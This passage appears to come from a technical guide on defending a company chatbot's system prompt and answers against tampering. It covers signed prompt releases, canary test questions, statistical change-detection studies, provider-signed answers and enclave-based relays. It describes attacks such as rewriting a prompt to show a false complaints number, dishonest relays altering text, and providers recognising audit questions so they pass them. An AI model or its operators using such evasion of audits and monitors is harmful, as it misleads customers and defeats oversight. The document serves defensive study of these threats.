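None of these measures works if an attacker controls the code that applies them. Someone who can publish changes to Marlow's page can remove the sanitiser, approve their own script and take the map out of its frame. An attacker who controls only a library that the page loads has slightly less freedom, because the CSP may still limit where the library can send data. But the library can replace the complaints number after the page has encoded it.

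## Protecting prompts and answers from alteration

Output encoding does not prevent a false telephone number from being displayed. To keep the number correct, Marlow has to control who can change the system prompt, and then find out what happens to prompts and answers on other companies' machines.

### From a manager's edit to the live prompt

Marlow's server reads the system prompt for every request but never needs to change it, so the server's database account should have read-only access to it. An attacker who found an injection flaw like the one CodeWall reported in Lilli could then read the prompt through the server, but not rewrite it. Managers would edit the prompt in a separate release tool with its own logins.

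The release tool should hold back each prompt edit until somebody other than its author approves it. The approver needs to see exactly what differs from the live version, and the approval should apply only to that text, so that the author can't add a sentence afterwards. Software has to enforce these rules. xAI had a review process when somebody changed Grok's prompt in May 2025, and the edit went live anyway.

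Even a careful reviewer can miss one changed digit in a long revision. Marlow could keep telephone numbers out of the prompt's free text and have the server insert them from the contact record the website also uses. A false number in that record would then also appear on the website, where more people might notice it.

A version history should record the full text, author, approver and time of each prompt release, and nobody who edits prompts should be able to delete entries. After an attack, staff could restore the last good version and work out which customers received altered answers. The history needs to cover everything the server adds to a customer's message, including tool descriptions and example conversations. A record of the stored prompt alone might have missed xAI's failure in July, when a code update reactivated obsolete instructions.

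A trial release to a small share of customers would catch many mistakes, but probably not an edit that changes only the complaints number.

### Why a hash needs a signature

Someone with database access could still change the prompt after its approval, so the server should check the text it loads. One way is to compare hashes, which are short codes that change completely if one letter of a text changes. With the hash function SHA-256, for example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If Marlow records the hash of the approved prompt, the server can hash the text it loads and check whether the two match.

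However, computing a hash requires no secret. If Marlow keeps the hash in the same database as the prompt, an attacker with write access can change the prompt, compute the new hash and save both, and the check will still pass. The check would catch little beyond accidental changes and careless attackers.

A digital signature lets the server detect an altered prompt. The release tool holds a private key and uses it to sign the hash of each approved prompt. The server holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Without the private key, an attacker who rewrites the prompt can't produce a valid signature for the new text, so the server rejects it and keeps using the last version that passed. The public key must be stored where the attacker can't replace it, such as in the server's program code.

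Old prompts have valid signatures too. An attacker could put back last year's version, perhaps with a telephone number that Marlow has since given up. The release tool should therefore sign a version number together with the text. The server accepts prompt *p* with version number *v* and signature *s* only if

Verify(*k*, H(*v*, *p*), *s*) is true, and *v* ≥ *m*

where *k* is the public key, H is the hash function and *m* is the oldest version that Marlow still allows. The attacker must not be able to change *m* either.

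| Control | Outsider who can write to the database | Insider who can approve changes |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only account for the server | Blocks changes made through the server, but not with a stolen administrator's password | No effect |
| Approval by a second person | No effect unless the server checks for it | The insider has to recruit or fool a colleague |
| Hash in the same database | The attacker replaces it | The release tool updates it as usual |
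| Signature that the server checks | Blocks altered text, and old text if it covers the version number | The release tool signs the edit once somebody approves it |
| Version history stored elsewhere | Lets staff find the change by comparing texts | Names the author and the approver |

The insider is harder to stop because a signature shows only that an edit went through the release tool. An insider who also administers that tool may be able to sign anything. Marlow can have different people make edits and administer the tool, and require a second approval for changes to payment details and telephone numbers, but these safeguards still depend on those people not working together.

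None of these controls affects a dishonest relay, which receives the prompt after the server has checked it.

### Test questions

Marlow can look for tampering from any source by asking its live chatbot questions with known answers. The questions should follow the same route as customers' questions, through the same cache and relay. If tampering changes a share *q* of the answers, the chance that *n* independent questions include at least one changed answer is

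1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If tampering changes 2% of the answers, the chance of getting at least one altered answer from 100 questions is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With a dozen questions the chance is only 22%, and Marlow would need 149 to reach 95%.

Test questions are hard to make independent, because staff who write 100 of them tend to write many about the same few subjects. If an edit affects only the complaints phone number and no question covers it, there is no chance of detecting the edit, however many questions there are. Repeating the same questions the next day doesn't help, because they still miss that subject. Marlow would do better to write questions about details an attacker could profit from changing, such as telephone numbers, payment details and links, and then vary the wording.

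The calculation also assumes that a wrong answer is easy to recognise. Suppose 1% of test answers look wrong even without tampering, because the model phrases them in a way the checking program doesn't expect. With 100 questions, at least one answer would look wrong on 63% of days, and staff would soon stop investigating. If they investigate only when four or more look wrong, false alarms fall to about 2% of days. But if tampering changes another 2% of the answers, the chance of an alarm that day is only about 35%.

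This problem affects questions with one short correct answer less, because a program can compare a telephone number digit by digit regardless of the wording around it. Marlow's server could check every answer this way and withhold any that contained a number or link missing from an approved list. The check would catch a false number whether it came from the prompt, the relay or the cache, provided the attacker couldn't edit the list, but it wouldn't catch a false statement about how refunds work.

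An attacker who knows the test questions can write a prompt that makes the model answer them correctly. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends test questions that look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider could otherwise recognise them and send them to the genuine model.

### Statistical tests for a change of any kind

An altered prompt may slightly shift the probabilities of many words, even in answers that look normal. Several research groups have tried to measure these shifts, which would mean defenders don't have to guess the attacker's subject.

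Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for inputs where two first words are almost exactly tied. A model gives each candidate word a score, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is in the choice. If only two words compete, with scores *a* and *b*, then at temperature *T* the probability of the first is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)/*T*))

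When the scores are tied, each word appears half the time. If a change to the system raises *a* by 0.01 and *T* is 0.001, the first word appears 99.995% of the time, and a few repeated requests will reveal the change. If the first word had already led by a full point, it would have appeared practically every time before and after the change.

To find these inputs, the researchers send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep the ones that produce different outputs. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services they tested. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that relies only on a model's output. They include changed system prompts among the changes that matter, but their theory concerns small changes to a model's weights, and they tested it on changes such as fine-tuning and pruning. Their results are therefore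 only indirect evidence about whether the method would detect one altered number in a long prompt.

Some services report the models' word probabilities directly, which makes monitoring cheaper still. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives a cost of $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing, an older method that compares the wording of answers. The study found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints from seven providers. It used a strict threshold, requiring the test statistic to exceed its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations, but the changes are unconfirmed. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details.

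Such monitoring could be useful even without an attacker. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one Claude model.

A test that detects a change may not reveal its cause, as *You've Changed* (2025) acknowledges about its own method. In *AgentProv*, for example, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five small models with each of three added system messages, leaving the weights unchanged. Model Equality Testing raised an alarm in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and for three of the five models, a system message consisting of a single space was enough to trigger it. The rank-based test raised eight alarms.

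The researchers count these as false alarms because they were trying to detect swapped models. For Marlow, which is also meant to detect altered prompts, they would be correct detections. The researchers' own test checks which tool a model picks when several would work equally well. It distinguished all 630 pairs of different models but flagged only one of the 15 prompt comparisons, so it would be a poor way to detect prompt tampering.

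Marlow could learn more by running both tests. If the wording of the answers has changed but the choice of tools hasn't, an altered prompt is a more likely explanation than a different model. Wang and colleagues tried both tests on nine third-party endpoints. Five reported more input tokens than the researchers had sent, a sign of added text. Model Equality Testing flagged all five, while the tool test flagged only the one with the most extra text. But Model Equality Testing also flagged three of the four endpoints without extra tokens, and outsiders can't verify what any of them was running.

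This evidence is also limited because the controlled comparisons tested a system message against none, which is a larger change than replacing one telephone number with another. Token counts probably wouldn't reveal that replacement either, since the new number may well be the same length.

Like the accuracy test on relays, the tool test can miss model substitution that affects only some requests. It no longer detected GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o when half of the requests went to the genuine model.

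The answers can't reliably confirm that a particular prompt is in use either. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints* (2026) tests a method for recognising copied system prompts from the answers to 25 questions. When both prompts ran on the same model, the method scored 0.876, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one task with short answers, adding a single sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the score from 0.978 to 0.547.

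### Answers signed by the provider

Signatures could protect answers as well as stored prompts. If the provider signed each answer, a relay couldn't change it without invalidating the signature.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to do this that also covers the request. Before sending Dana's question, Marlow's server hashes the complete request, including the system prompt. The provider hashes the request it receives and the answer it produces, then signs the two hashes together. Marlow's server checks the signature and compares the hashes with its own hashes of the request it sent and the answer it received. If the relay has changed the telephone number in the prompt or the answer, the corresponding hashes differ.

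The relay could remove the signature, so Marlow has to treat an unsigned answer as a failure. Marlow also needs to get the provider's public key from a source the relay doesn't control. Some relays have legitimate reasons to change text, such as filling in default settings. Under Guan's scheme, a relay that Marlow trusts can sign a receipt for each change. The receipt identifies who made the change but doesn't show that the change was reasonable.

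Streamed answers require more care, because a relay could drop a fragment or cut the answer short. The scheme links the fragments in a chain, where each new value depends on the previous one:

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁, H(*i*, fragment *i*))

The provider signs the last value, which changes if anyone removes, adds or reorders a fragment. But Dana may read a false telephone number before the signature arrives. The provider can sign intermediate values to shorten the delay, or Marlow can wait for the whole answer before displaying it.

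Luo and colleagues' scheme signs only the parts of an answer that make an agent act, such as the name of a tool and the values passed to it. Honest relays often reformat answers, for example by reordering the fields, and a signature over the exact bytes, as proposed in a draft technical standard by Flores, would reject these harmless changes. In their tests, Luo and colleagues' scheme blocked every altered tool call and rejected none of 694 genuine responses.

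For Marlow, that would stop a relay from redirecting a refund but not from changing a telephone number in the text of the answer, which remains unsigned. Guan's scheme covers the text. It puts the data into a standard form before hashing, so reordering fields does not change the hash, but a relay that reworded anything would need a receipt.

Signatures seem to add too little delay to be the obstacle. Luo and colleagues measured 2.97 milliseconds of extra work per call, about 0.02% of the model's response time. Guan reports about half a millisecond to check an ordinary signed answer, but on a single computer with a simulated provider. In Luo's study, the researchers' own gateway did the signing, so neither result shows how a large provider's systems would perform.

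No major provider is known to sign its answers in this way. Luo and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that providers attach no integrity tags that a recipient can verify. In March 2026, the blogger meawoppl argued that every major lab could start signing answers immediately, because the cryptography is standard and the labs already authenticate every request.

People outside the conversation can check a signature later. In *AI Attestation Receipts*, an individual's draft for an internet standard, Chueayen (2026) points out that when somebody questions an AI system's decision, the party being questioned often produced the only record. A signed receipt would let an independent reviewer check that record without contacting the signer.

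A signed answer can still be false. Guan stresses that the scheme can't rule out a hidden prompt on the provider's side or prove which model produced the answer. It also doesn't protect against tampering before the request leaves Marlow. If an intruder has rewritten the stored prompt, the provider will sign the false answer that results, and both hashes will match.

### Relays in attested hardware

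A company that doesn't want to wait for providers could choose a relay that can prove what software it runs. Xie and colleagues built one that handles prompts and answers in an enclave, an isolated area of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read or alter. Billing and account selection run outside the enclave.

The hardware hashes the program in the enclave and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the platform's vendor. This signed statement is called an attestation. A small program on Marlow's side compares the hash with that of a program Marlow has already examined, and sends the prompt only if they match. The check must come first because a dishonest relay could read any prompt sent before it.

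An attestation identifies the program but can't show that it is trustworthy. To check that, Marlow would have to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that its hash matches the attested one. Xie and colleagues kept the critical code to 851 lines to make this practical. When they planted ten flaws in a small test version, the coding agent Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The operator also has to record each release in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, which makes it hard to show Marlow a different program from the one other customers see.

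For a small request, the relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same software without the enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for 2.0. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay grew with the size of the request, to 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 milliseconds for four. Dana wouldn't notice the delay on a typed question, since the model takes about a second to answer.

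Marlow would still have to trust the hardware and its vendor, the code review, and the authorities that certify the provider's web address. The relay's operator could refuse requests and could see the size and timing of the encrypted traffic. Attackers have sometimes used this information to reconstruct parts of a streamed answer. Mandatory padding inside the enclave would hide the sizes, but the prototype doesn't include it.

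The protection also ends when the enclave forwards the request. The program contains a fixed list of destinations, so the operator can't divert a prompt to an address of its own. But one of the three services in the researchers' tests was OpenRouter, which is itself a relay. Unless the next relay also runs attested code, it can read and change everything that the first one protected.

The proof is available only to the client that checks the live connection, which here is Marlow's server. Marlow couldn't use it months later to show Dana or a court what the model had written. A signed receipt could do that, and the researchers suggest adding receipts for customers who need them. At least one gateway, from OpenGradient, already runs in an enclave and signs a hash of each response, though the signature comes from the gateway rather than the company that runs the model.

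### What a published prompt proves

Dana can't check any of this herself. She could at least read Marlow's system prompt if Marlow published it, as Anthropic does for its own apps. Outsiders could then look for instructions they object to, compare versions, and try the prompt on the same model to see how it affects the answers.

*AISPA* (2026) argues for this kind of outside scrutiny because chatbots now give legal and financial advice under instructions that their users can't see. It accepts that companies have partly legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a published prompt can help attackers and reveal design choices to competitors. It also cites a tribunal's decision against a company whose chatbot had invented a refund policy, and concludes that legal responsibility "flows to whoever controls the system prompt". That seems to stretch the decision, since the quoted finding is that the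 company failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and it doesn't address who controlled the prompt.

A published prompt may differ from the one in use. xAI's public copy, for example, was incomplete. Outsiders can look for a difference by comparing the service's answers with those the published prompt produces, but a mismatch could also come from a new model version, a search result or a filter.

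Marlow could make its published record more reliable by putting the hash of every release in a public log like the one for enclave programs, so that it couldn't quietly rewrite the record after a complaint. To keep the prompt secret, it could publish only the hash and show the text to an auditor. It should add a long random value to the prompt before hashing, because somebody who knew the rest of the prompt could otherwise try telephone numbers until one produced the published hash.

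The log would still not show what the server had sent to the model. To show that, Marlow would have to use an enclave to run the code that assembles its requests, and include the approved prompt in the program that the hardware hashes. An auditor could then confirm which prompt that program uses. But Marlow could also run a second copy of the chatbot outside the enclave, so Dana would need software on her device to check which copy had answered her.
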